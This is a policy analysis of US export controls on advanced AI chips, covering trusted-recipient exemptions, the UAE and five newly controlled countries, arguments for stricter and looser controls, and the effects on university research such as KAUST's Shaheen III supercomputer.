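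The five countries also differ in how well they control their own exports, though exporters now need a licence for all five. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* calls Singapore's controls robust and notes that Malaysia began requiring a permit in July 2025 to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. It considers Thailand more exposed, after reports in May linked a Bangkok company to alleged diversion schemes.

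The differences between countries matter again when officials review applications, which they do case by case. National Law Review lists the effectiveness of the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS among the factors they consider. If officials share Fulcrum's view, a buyer in Singapore should therefore have an easier time getting approval than a similar buyer in Thailand. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the requirement after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion of the rule.

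### The exclusion for American companies

A company does not need to apply for the exclusion from this requirement. It qualifies if it, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States, provided that the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The reports cover:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its export classification and its TPP
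- the number of items and the date.

Suppliers must report shipments by the first business day of the following month. The first reports, covering shipments made on or after November 19, were due on December 1, less than two weeks after the rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security has posted reporting instructions and warned that they may change.

The reports should give BIS a good record of which American companies receive chips in the five countries, and how many. They will show much less about what happens to the chips afterwards. Suppose a company receives 1,000 chips a month for ten months and someone steals 200 of them. The suppliers' reports would still add up to 10,000. To find the loss, BIS would need a count at the data centre, which the VEU terms required but these reports do not.

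A small difference in wording could also make the exclusion much wider than the UAE list. In the UAE, the ultimate consignee and all end users must be on the list. For the five countries, Morrison Foerster, A&O Shearman and National Law Review all describe an exclusion for an American "ultimate consignee or end user". Suppose a Malaysian company receives servers for its own building and an American cloud company is the end user. The UAE's wording would cover this shipment only if both companies were on the list, while the wording for the five countries might cover it because the end user is American. BIS could still settle the point, since it is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

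Local organisations face stricter rules. A Singaporean hospital that wants to buy 100 AI chips needs its supplier to obtain a licence, while Google can bring in thousands without one. The hospital may find it easier to rent computing time from Google. Renting would keep the chips with a company that BIS can supervise more easily, and would also help American cloud companies compete with local ones.

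The exclusion removes only the new requirement for the five countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says that other export controls still apply. For example, an American company's data centre in Malaysia is still subject to the 12 million TPP control on computing power for restricted-country companies.

### Is a trusted company enough?

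Whether a guarded building can be trusted depends on who runs it. The best reason for relying on companies instead is that the US government can punish them. An American company has assets and executives in the United States, and investigators can demand its records without asking a foreign government for help.

In February 2026, for example, Applied Materials, a California company that makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay about $252 million for illegally shipping machines to a Chinese company. The penalty was twice the value of the machines and the most the law allowed. The company also agreed to several audits, and the managers responsible no longer work there.

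But the same case is evidence against relying on a company's headquarters. In 2021 and 2022 Applied Materials sent the machines to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China. The penalty came about four years later. In July 2025 BIS fined another Californian company, Cadence, $95 million after employees of its Chinese subsidiary knowingly passed technology to organisations that develop supercomputers in support of China's military. Exemptions that automatically cover subsidiaries rely on the parent company to control offices like these.

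BIS can also punish a foreign company that cares about its American business. In June 2026 it fined Bosch, a German company, about $36 million over shipments to the Chinese technology company Huawei, after Bosch reported the violations itself. These three cases, which concern equipment, software and sensors, show that a well-known company with a compliance department can break the rules for years. They are too few to show how often large companies do so.

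BIS's decisions suggest that it had commercial reasons as well as security ones. When it removed foreign chip factories in China from the VEU programme in August 2025, it called their status a loophole and complained that no American-owned factory had the same privilege. The November exclusion gives American companies a privilege that their foreign competitors lack. BIS's wish to see G42 become American is also consistent with a preference for American companies.

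Trust in the company is easiest to justify for the eight American companies on the UAE list, which are large and well known and were chosen individually by BIS. It is harder to justify for a small American company that opens a data centre in Thailand. Such a company qualifies solely because of where it is headquartered, and nobody has to examine its security, customers or record.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would require more of such companies. Its main purpose is to give Congress the power to block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, but it would also exempt "trusted" American companies from licences for chips they send to other countries if they met security conditions. This would bring back some of the vetting in the Data Center VEU, though only for American companies.

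The president may want a different approach. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that he recently commented on possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

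## Objections from those who want stricter controls and those who want looser ones

Exemptions for trusted recipients draw criticism from people who want stricter controls and from people who want looser ones. The first group, which includes Republicans and Democrats in Congress, wants officials to keep deciding on large exports one at a time and to refuse some of them. The second, which includes chipmakers and several foreign governments, thinks the United States controls too many chips and that exemptions undo only part of the harm. Defenders of exemptions agree with the first group that controls are necessary, but think continuing supervision of a vetted site can replace a decision on every order.

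The Trump administration has pleased and annoyed both groups at different times. It dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and exempted approved companies in the UAE, then in November 2026 added licence requirements for five more countries.

### The case for keeping licences

When BIS announced the UAE exemption in July 2026, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who served in both the Trump and Biden administrations, wrote that the country would become one of the world's main AI computing centres "but also a backdoor for China", as Eastland and King reported in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*. In November, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, urged Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act, which they are sponsoring, and "cut off the various pathways through which China accesses advanced chips", according to The Korea Times' *US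 lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

One of the main worries among those who want stricter controls is that a review goes out of date as an operator's staff, investors and customers change. Under individual licences, officials can review the operator again whenever it orders more chips.

G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company on the UAE list, shows how hard it is to keep such a review current. According to Mail.ru's *Politico*, a Russian-language account of that outlet's reporting, Commerce Department staff advised against easing controls on the UAE in 2025, partly because G42 used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and relied on systems that outsiders could get into. But NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that G42 removed Huawei equipment and tightened its compliance after American officials complained.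 Both accounts could be right if they describe different dates or different parts of the company. In an August 2026 letter, Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked the Commerce Secretary what specific changes in the UAE's conduct had persuaded him that the risk was gone (Kamlager-Dove's office, 2026).

Ending a licence requirement can also end the conditions that came with it. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) warned that limits on China's remote use of data centres in the UAE would disappear, because BIS had imposed them through licences that approved companies no longer needed. BIS has since partly closed this gap with its worldwide control on data centres. But a Chinese company renting 700 H100s in Abu Dhabi would use about 11.1 million TPP, below the 12 million threshold.

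The best reply is that under a good exemption, oversight continues after the review. Capacity Media's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?* notes that Data Center VEU holders would have had to send regular reports and admit inspectors. American and Emirati officials have also kept talking about security. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that after a meeting in March 2026, the State Department said that the UAE would keep its access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" and that G42 and its American partners were exploring a shared monitoring system.

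This is mainly a factual dispute about how often vetted operators change in ways that matter and whether their reports would show it. The reply is much weaker for the UAE list, because its published terms require no regular reports from recipients. The exclusion for American companies in the five newly controlled countries requires monthly reports, but these cover shipments, not later changes at the data centre.

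Mistaken approvals are also harder to undo than mistaken refusals. A buyer who is refused a licence loses some time if BIS later changes its mind, but BIS has no easy way to recover chips from another country after letting them go to the wrong buyer.

Defenders can point out that the same is true of licensed chips, and BIS does have some legal power over chips after delivery. According to National Law Review, a foreign data centre that starts to supply more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company must get authorisation even for chips it installed earlier. Chips also lose some of their military and commercial value as better ones appear. The speed of that decline is a factual question, but two people who agree on the odds of a leak may still disagree, because of their values, about how much extra weight to give an irreversible loss.

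### Money, favours and rival computing centres

BIS can end an exemption, but this gets harder once companies have spent billions of dollars relying on it. G42 is working with OpenAI and Oracle on a five-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi. If BIS caught G42 breaking the rules and removed its exempt status, the American partners would suffer too and have good reason to lobby against the decision. The US government would also have to consider the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge and the future of American military bases.

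Many experts already doubt that BIS is serious about the terms it set for G42. G42's approval expires in April 2027 unless BIS renews it or, on one reading of the rule, G42 becomes an American company. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and did not know whether to take it seriously.

Defenders could point to the expiry date. When an approval expires automatically, officials have to act to continue it, so a partner's lobbyists must win a new decision instead of just blocking one. BIS has also removed companies from its older VEU programme, and April 2027 should provide some evidence of whether it would do the same to an important partner. A renewal then would not prove the critics right, because G42 might have met every condition, but a renewal without any published explanation would strengthen their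 case.

Critics of the UAE exemption also say that approval has become a diplomatic favour. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, and others agreed to invest $500 million in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company for a 49% stake. Sheikh Tahnoon also controls G42. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Emirati officials lobbied the White House directly for better treatment under the export rules after the war with Iran began. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. An American official told the Journal that the UAE had shown it was a reliable ally by fighting alongside the United States.

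Warren set out the objection in a letter of August 5, 2026, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She wrote that the administration had reportedly overruled career staff, and that the UAE had a long history as a transshipment hub for goods bound for China and elsewhere in the Middle East. She also pointed out that the UAE is the only country in Group A:5 that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes. These regimes, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, are groups of countries that coordinate their rules on sensitive goods.

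However, licences do not keep politics out of the decision. G42's November 2025 permission to buy chips came through the ordinary licensing process, but the Commerce Department reportedly first pressed the UAE to keep its investment promises, according to Just Security. If every order needs approval, both governments can bargain over each one. Defenders of exemptions would instead publish the standards and require several departments to agree, as BIS did with the Data Center VEU. Warren, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks seem to want something similar, since they all asked whether the Departments of State, Defense and Energy took part in the UAE decision.

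This dispute is partly factual, over what analysis the Commerce Department did and whether the investment influenced anyone. It is also partly about values, since someone who thinks chips are a proper reward for an ally in wartime will not be troubled to learn that they were given for that reason.

McGuire also argues that exports to the UAE will worsen the shortage of AI chips in the United States and slow construction there, an objection that would apply even if no chips were diverted. Senate Democrats made the same argument about the 2025 deals with Gulf countries, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis. BIS put no cap on what approved companies in the UAE can buy, so the amounts could be very large. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that ratio, the five-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi would hold about 1.75 million.

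A facility's location can also expose it to military attack, against which guards and cameras offer little protection. Iranian drones and missiles have hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and in August Just Security reported that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March.

BIS could partly answer this objection by limiting the exemption. Its January 2025 terms would have required each American holder to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The UAE has promised only matching investment. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chipmaker Cerebras, defends the July decision on different grounds. He told Eastland and King that countries which support American values should "remain within our technology ecosystem".

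The Gulf may also be a weaker rival than McGuire fears. Just Security modelled a UAE data centre with a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. Even on these fairly mild assumptions, it would probably earn lower returns than a similar project in the United States.

Whether an exported chip would otherwise have run in an American data centre is a factual question that depends on how quickly American companies can find buildings and electricity. Judging whether a large computing industry in a partner country is good or bad for the United States also requires deciding what foreign policy should achieve.

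### An exemption in the stricter side's own bill

Many supporters of stricter controls accept some exemptions. The Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries, and would require 30 days' notice to Congress before the Commerce Department could license exports of other advanced AI chips to them. But like the House version, it would make it easier for trusted American companies to export chips to allies, according to a summary by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the chips would have to stay under American ownership and control. In a statement published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, praised the House version for combining oversight by Congress "with faster exports to trusted allies".

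These supporters therefore disagree with defenders of the Data Center VEU mainly about foreign operators. They would let Microsoft run chips in an allied country but would not let a local company with equally good security do the same.

The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill would also include the Chip Security Act, under which the Commerce Department would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

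### The case for looser controls

Nvidia has been the most prominent opponent of broad controls. In January 2025 it called the AI Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided" and complained that the rule would restrict "mainstream computing applications" (The National, 2025). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that he supported export controls and wanted American companies to get the best chips first, but that Nvidia must also "be able to compete around the world" (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025).

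David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, argued that officials exaggerated the danger of smuggling. He said the product is a server rack about eight feet tall that weighs two tons, but people talk as if someone could carry the chips away in a briefcase. An inspector can visit a data centre and count the racks.

Defenders of exemptions agree that large sites are easier to check, since their own case depends on it. They can reply that this justifies exempting inspected sites, not chips in general. Many H100s come in eight-chip servers that weigh about 130 kilograms, which a few people could load into a van. A thief who took whole racks, each holding 72 of Nvidia's B200 chips, would need only five to exceed the 12 million TPP threshold.

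Huang weakened the argument further in Senate testimony on December 3, 2026. He conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and said it had happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reported that Warren contrasted this with Huang's earlier claims that Nvidia tracked every chip.

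Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre operator, after Megaspeed blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. Inspectors can easily count two-ton racks, but only if they can get into the building. Resolving this factual dispute requires evidence on how often inspectors get in and what they find.

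Those who want looser controls also object that security requirements favour a few giant companies, because much of the cost of security is the same however many chips a site has. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes more than four full-time workers, whether the building holds 500 chips or 50,000. If all security costs were fixed like this, the smaller site would pay 100 times as much per chip.

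The country limits of January 2025 would have added to the disadvantage. The middle tier covered most countries outside the close allies and the embargoed group. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, told companies in this tier that without National VEU status they would be racing other local importers for their country's shared allowance. A company that won the status could eventually install more than six times as much computing power as that whole allowance. But it would have to invest in compliance and often give up business ties to China, which is usually easier for a large company.

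One reply is that chips stolen from a small site are just as dangerous as chips stolen from a large one. BIS had also planned a separate exception for small orders, which would have been enough for most university laboratories. That was a reasonable answer in 2025, but BIS has since abolished the exception, and eight of the ten companies on the UAE list are large American ones. An accountant could work out the cost of compliance, but deciding how much competition to give up for how much security requires a value judgment.

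The Trump administration seems to have been influenced most by the argument that partners will buy Chinese hardware if they can't get American chips. The administration warned in 2025 that blanket restrictions could push allies and emerging markets towards Chinese suppliers, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Sacks said the country that "builds its partner ecosystem the fastest" would win, according to Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025). Middle East Eye reported that Huawei had approached Saudi Arabia and the UAE about AI chips, though not its most advanced ones.

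Defenders think exemptions are the better way to keep these customers, because the United States can ask for something in return. Hughes Hubbard & Reed thought the January 2025 rule was "very much designed to make VEUs choose" between American and Chinese suppliers. If G42 did remove its Huawei equipment under American pressure, the prospect of better chips probably helped. The United States would have had less to offer if G42 could already buy those chips freely. But G42 is only one company, with a very rich owner, and a poorer buyer might have taken the cheaper Chinese chips.

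This too is mostly a question of fact. Answering it requires knowing how many good AI chips Chinese companies can spare for export, and what buyers did after the United States turned them down or kept them waiting.

According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, Nvidia and AMD make the related claim that overly broad restrictions will encourage China to develop its own chips faster. This argument is mostly about sales to China and has little bearing on whether a vetted data centre in, say, Thailand should need a licence.

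### The countries in the middle tier

The AI Diffusion Rule put some 150 countries in its middle tier, and many of their governments were furious, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The tier included India, Israel, Mexico, Switzerland and the Gulf states, as well as Poland and Estonia, which are both NATO members.

Some of them also had a practical reason to complain, because licensing was slow. G42 got permission in November 2025 to buy chips, but only a first batch of unknown size had arrived by the time BIS changed the rule in July 2026.

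Defenders of exemptions can say that the middle tier was less harsh than it sounded, because BIS would have presumed approval for orders up to each country's limit, and companies that wanted more could have applied for VEU status. They share the looser side's concern about delay, which was one of their reasons for proposing exemptions. But they have no good answer to a Polish official who objects to the ranking itself. That disagreement is about values, since the official might accept every American estimate of diversion and still think that an ally should not have to prove it can be trusted.

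For most of these countries the dispute is now over, because the middle tier never took effect and BIS has deleted it. A buyer in Warsaw, for example, generally needs no exemption. But tracking chips could start a similar dispute. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, warns in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that policies like the Chip Security Act could erode foreign customers' trust in American technology, and that this trust helped make American chips dominant.

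### The disputed questions of fact

Four questions of fact remain after one sets the disagreements about values aside. Each position depends on roughly the following answers.

| Question | Stricter controls | Exemptions for vetted sites | Looser controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does science gain from easier access to chips? | Little that licensed or rented chips could not provide | Enough to justify a small risk of diversion | A lot, including at places too small to win an exemption |
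| Do vetted recipients leak chips? | Yes, or they will as their owners and customers change | Rarely, if supervision continues after approval | Rarely, even without elaborate conditions |
| Does anyone detect the leaks? | Often not, or too late | Usually, through counts and inspections | Usually, because racks are big and easy to count |
| Is hardware the right thing to guard? | Yes, but remote use needs controls too | Yes, if operators also check their customers | Less than keeping the world on American chips |

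Both sides have said less about science than about other issues. Warren's letter, the one from Kamlager-Dove and Meeks, and Just Security's article are about security, money and alliances, and none discusses what researchers would gain or lose.

Those who want stricter controls have partly shifted their attention from hardware exports to remote access. Scott opened the December hearing by complaining that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

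## What exemptions do for scientific research

An exemption can help a laboratory only if its suppliers would otherwise need a licence, and in most countries they don't. JUPITER in Germany, Alps in Switzerland and Isambard-AI in Britain are among the largest scientific computers built with Nvidia chips, and exporters can ship to all three countries without a licence. The claim that exemptions keep advanced computing open to science therefore concerns laboratories in places such as the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Central Asia. The best-documented case is King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, which ordered a supercomputer in 2022 and took ownership of its AI chips only in October 2025.

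### The size of scientific machines

The KAUST machine, Shaheen III, has 2,800 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025). The GH200 combines a conventional processor with an AI chip that has about the same rating as an H100, so the machine totals about 44 million TPP. The three European machines use the same chip and are roughly two to nine times as large.

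University clusters are much smaller. *HPC / AI Activities at KAUST & the Middle East* (Lee, 2023) lists 64 servers with four A100s each at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, along with some other Nvidia systems. The A100 came before the H100 and has about a third of its rating. In June 2026, KAUST offered its researchers time on Orix, a cloud cluster with 64 H100s and 64 H200s (*Cloud Request on Orix*, 2026).

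The last column of the table gives the number of calendar years in which each operator could have collected its chips under the Low Processing Performance exception.

| Machine | AI chips | Million TPP | Calendar years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 380 | 15 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 170 | 7 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 86 | 4 |
| Shaheen III, Saudi Arabia | 2,800 | 44 | 2 |
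| Orix, rented by KAUST | 128 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Abu Dhabi university cluster, A100s only | 256 | 1.3 | 1 |

Some university machines have no AI chips. For example, Lee described a cluster at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia with 3,944 conventional processor cores, which researchers use for geology, chemistry and materials science. Controls on AI chips make little difference to work on such machines.

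Few scientists need a whole supercomputer to themselves. Lee reported that 115 KAUST faculty used the university's previous machine, Shaheen II. If the same number shared Shaheen III's AI chips equally, each would have about 24. But some projects, such as training a language model, need hundreds of chips at once. For those projects, the largest block a group can reserve matters more than the average share.

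### The Low Processing Performance exception

BIS created this exception in January 2025 for small orders. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that a senior official gave universities and research organisations as examples of the buyers it would help. However, any buyer could qualify unless it or its ultimate parent was based in Macau or a Group D:5 country.

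A recipient could get up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or 1,699 H100s, which BIS considered well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. The university first had to certify to the exporter that the order would not take it over the limit. The exporter had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping, and give notice of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. If the university reached the annual limit, it had to tell BIS directly. It did not need the guards, outside assessors or staff vetting that BIS required of data centres with validated end-user (VEU) status.

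The exception would still have been awkward for some universities to use. BIS excluded sales through distributors and transfers within a country, so a university that normally bought its servers from a local dealer would have had to find an exporter willing to ship to it directly. The limit also applied to whoever owned the chips, so a university's departments would presumably have had to share it.

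The allowance reset each January, so KAUST could in principle have received 1,699 chips in December and the other 1,101 a few weeks later. But if a university had wanted a machine the size of Alps, its first chips would have been obsolete by the time the last arrived. For newer chips, the annual limit was only about 750 B200s or 500 B300s.

The design also had a security weakness. Ten shell companies could each have ordered 1,699 H100s a year, and BIS would have had to work out from certificates and notices that the companies were connected.

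There is no public record of a laboratory using the exception. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and which it deleted in November 2026.

The deletion affected countries differently. For a laboratory in Poland, the exception would have eased a licence requirement that the same rule introduced, so removing both restored the laboratory's earlier position. A Saudi laboratory already needed a licence, and it lost the prospect of an easier way to obtain chips.

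### Which laboratories need a licence

In December 2026 the position for the most advanced AI chips is as follows.

| Location of the laboratory | Does its supplier need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Most of Europe, and countries such as Japan, India and Mexico | No, for ordinary research |
| Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and others in Groups D:1 and D:4, except those also in A:5 or A:6 | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
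| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Yes, unless the recipient is a government agency or an approved company |
| Macau, and China, Russia, Iran and others in Group D:5 | Yes, and officials will refuse most applications |

A laboratory that belongs to a company from Macau or a Group D:5 country needs a licensed supplier wherever it is.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have grouped countries very differently, with Switzerland in the middle tier. It would not have affected the chips already in Alps, because BIS planned to count only new shipments. Replacing Alps with a machine of the same rating would have used about 22% of Switzerland's shared allowance for 2025 to 2027, and a machine three times as powerful would have used about 65%. Swiss companies without VEU status would have shared the rest. The centre that runs Alps could have avoided the shared limit by applying for VEU status, but it would then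 have had to meet the security terms.

The best-known objections from second-tier countries were about status and trade. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS cited the burden on industry and diplomatic tension with these countries when it abandoned the rule. Neither reason is evidence of how the rule affected laboratories. No Swiss project lost chips under the unenforced rule, and the harm to research remained hypothetical.

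### The Saudi university's supercomputer

KAUST ordered Shaheen III from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) in September 2022, a month before the first US controls on AI chips. The order included 704 servers with four AI chips each, or 2,816 chips in all. HPE expected the whole system to be running in 2023, according to insideHPC's *Shaheen III* (2022).

A year later Lee, who managed KAUST's research computing facilities, said the AI chips were due in 2024. BIS did not extend its general licence requirement to Saudi Arabia until October 2023, after Lee spoke, but Nvidia had told investors that August that it already needed licences for some sales in the Middle East. The GH200 was also a new product, so ordinary production delays could explain the first postponement.

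In October 2023, *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* (Kerr, Al-Atrush and Liu, 2023) reported fears at KAUST that the university's Chinese partnerships would upset the US government. It described AceGPT, an Arabic language model launched by Jinchao Xu, a mathematician at KAUST. His partners were the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, according to OODA Loop's article of the same title.

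Shilov reported in *U.S. delays Nvidia, AMD AI GPU export licenses to Middle East* that in 2024 American officials delayed licences for large AI chip sales to the Middle East, and left some applications unanswered, while they reviewed the security risks. Shilov named Saudi Arabia but not KAUST, so it is unclear whether the university's chips were delayed.

KAUST's internal rules suggest what conditions are attached to its American equipment. In March 2024, its *KSL Shaheen HPC Systems Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) limited use of its systems to research in fields such as solar energy, desalination, Red Sea ecology and computational genomics. By October, KAUST had relaxed these limits considerably. Its *Supercomputing Core Laboratory High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions* (2024) permitted any research allowed by university policy and export rules on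 Ibex, a smaller cluster. For the part of Shaheen III with conventional processors, KAUST kept a list of permitted fields but added others, including climate, health and data science.

The university banned military, intelligence and weapons work on both systems. It checked outside users against US government lists and required quarterly progress reports for projects on Shaheen III. Chinese organisations and citizens were among those who could apply, subject to screening and the terms of the US licences. These rules did not cover Shaheen III's new AI chips, and KAUST has not published the licence conditions for those chips.

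In autumn 2024 KAUST's new president, Edward Byrne, signalled that the university would cut ties with China if those ties put its access to American chips at risk, according to GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China*. It is unclear whether KAUST then ended any partnerships, but his statement is good evidence that the United States can use chips to influence a university's choice of partners. Supporters of exemptions rarely consider how this influence can harm research. For example, a university's mathematicians may lose collaborators so that its chemists can use a faster computer.

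KAUST took ownership of 2,800 chips in October 2025 and expected researchers to start using them early in 2026. It said it had met all of BIS's licence conditions. The part of KAUST's supercomputer with AI chips ranked 18th in the world and ran a standard speed test more than three times as fast as the part with conventional processors, according to KAUST's *Shaheen III Supercomputer*. The university planned to use it for Arabic language models, an automated chemistry laboratory, the diagnosis of rare diseases and a simulation of the Arabian Peninsula's air, sea and land.

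The handover came about two years after HPE's original target. Licensing may well have caused some of the delay, but no public account separates its effect from that of production or installation problems. GZERO Media also reported in 2024 that a Saudi government agency was waiting for US approval to buy 5,000 Nvidia chips for an Arabic language model. The pending application shows that researchers had to wait, but not how the wait affected their work.

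KAUST got its chips under licence conditions, so a university can obtain a large machine without an exemption. It is unclear whether an exemption would have been faster. BIS did not open the Data Center VEU until October 2024, and KAUST would have needed a detailed review and assurances from the Saudi government. An exemption would probably have helped more with its next order, because officials would already have examined the university.

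Even with an exemption, researchers would have kept much of their paperwork. KAUST's *Development Project Proposal Shaheen III CPU* (2025) requires those who want time on the conventional part of Shaheen III to give their citizenship and answer questions about military work, restrictions on collaborators and plans for publication. The university also reviews purchases of AI chips, even for a single desktop workstation, under its *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure*. Most of these checks concern who will use the equipment and why, so an exemption that only removes the licence for each shipment would leave them in place, and BIS might demand more of them in return.

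### Universities in the UAE

None of the approved companies on the UAE list is a university, so the main question for a university there is whether it counts as a government agency.

In the Federal Register, BIS excludes government-owned corporations, contractors and grantees from the term "government agencies" in a passage on Strategic Trade Authorization, the licence exception for other sensitive goods. Its passage on AI chips also approves "government agencies" but does not repeat the exclusion, which probably applies there too.

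BIS did not mention universities in either passage. United Arab Emirates University, a federal institution, could argue that it is part of the government. But if it is a separate legal body that depends on government funding, it looks more like a grantee. A private university without government grants would be neither an agency nor a grantee, and would need its own approval. A careful exporter would probably not ship to any of these universities without asking BIS.

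American ownership does not guarantee an exemption either. New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi would apparently need separate approval, because the university is not one of the eight American companies on the list. Under the broader exclusion for American recipients in Malaysia, an American university's campus in Kuala Lumpur might receive chips without a licence, but the University of Malaya could not.

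A UAE university can still ask BIS to add it to the list, or rely on an ordinary licence, which officials review with a presumption of approval. These routes may work well enough, but having to use them makes the exemption much less useful to scientists than to the large companies that BIS named in advance.

### Security on a university budget

The January 2025 security terms for the Data Center VEU suited companies with large, closed buildings. The total cost for a university is unknown, but suppose guards, staff vetting and the yearly outside assessment cost $1 million a year, and a chip with its share of a server costs $35,000. Security would then cost as much each year as about 29 chips, which is a much larger share of the budget for a small cluster than for a large one.

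| Site | Security cost per chip each year | Share of the purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| 128 chips | $7,813 | 22% |
| 2,800 chips | $357 | 1% |
| 25,000 chips | $40 | 0.1% |

The actual cost for a small site might be lower, since a university may already have guards and a secure server room. But it would still have to meet a cybersecurity standard that few campuses need for anything else. KAUST is a poor guide to what others can afford, because it is unusually rich.

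Other terms conflict with how universities work. Vetting staff would be difficult in a department that recruits internationally. The ban on joint research with military users would be hard to enforce because professors often start partnerships without seeking approval, whereas a company's lawyers can usually list its partnerships.

Without the small-order exception, a laboratory in a country with a licence requirement has no exemption suited to its size. Several universities could share a secure national machine, or they could rent computing power.

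### Computing time instead of chips

Many scientists don't need to own chips. In January 2025 BIS argued that people everywhere could still use the most advanced models through applications and programming interfaces, despite its limits on where companies could build large clusters. That access may be enough for a biologist who wants a model to summarise papers or write code. A researcher who trains a model on new data or simulates the climate needs computing time, but can get it on a machine someone else owns.

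Shared machines have worked in Saudi Arabia. Lee reported that KAUST had provided computing time to 157 users from 18 other organisations in the country. In 2016 the oil company Saudi Aramco used Shaheen II to run a trillion-cell simulation of millions of years of oil movement in ten hours. No other computer in Saudi Arabia could handle the job, which is clear evidence that a local machine made new work possible. However, Shaheen II used conventional processors, and the main beneficiary was an oil company.

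Orix shows the limits of renting. KAUST offered it only for a limited period and for internal projects with no outside collaborators, "whether formal or informal", so a KAUST team working with a Saudi hospital could not use it for their joint project. KAUST does not explain the restriction, which could come from its export compliance rules, its contract with the provider or a wish to keep scarce chips for its own staff.

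Researchers also had to explain why the university's own equipment was inadequate. KAUST was offering these 128 chips months after it expected Shaheen III's AI chips to come into use, which suggests that even 2,800 chips of its own had not met all its needs. Groups could reserve time, but anyone using idle chips had to accept that their job might stop at any moment. A program that didn't save its progress regularly could lose much of its work.

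Whether renting is cheaper depends on how busy the chips are. If a university can rent an H100 for $2.50 an hour or buy one for $35,000, including its share of a server, renting costs as much as buying after 14,000 hours, or about 19 months of continuous use. A group that needs the chip for 1,000 hours a year would take 14 years to reach that point, long after the chip was obsolete. Buyers also pay for electricity, cooling and staff, so renting makes sense for most occasional users, while a busy national centre will usually do better with its own machine.

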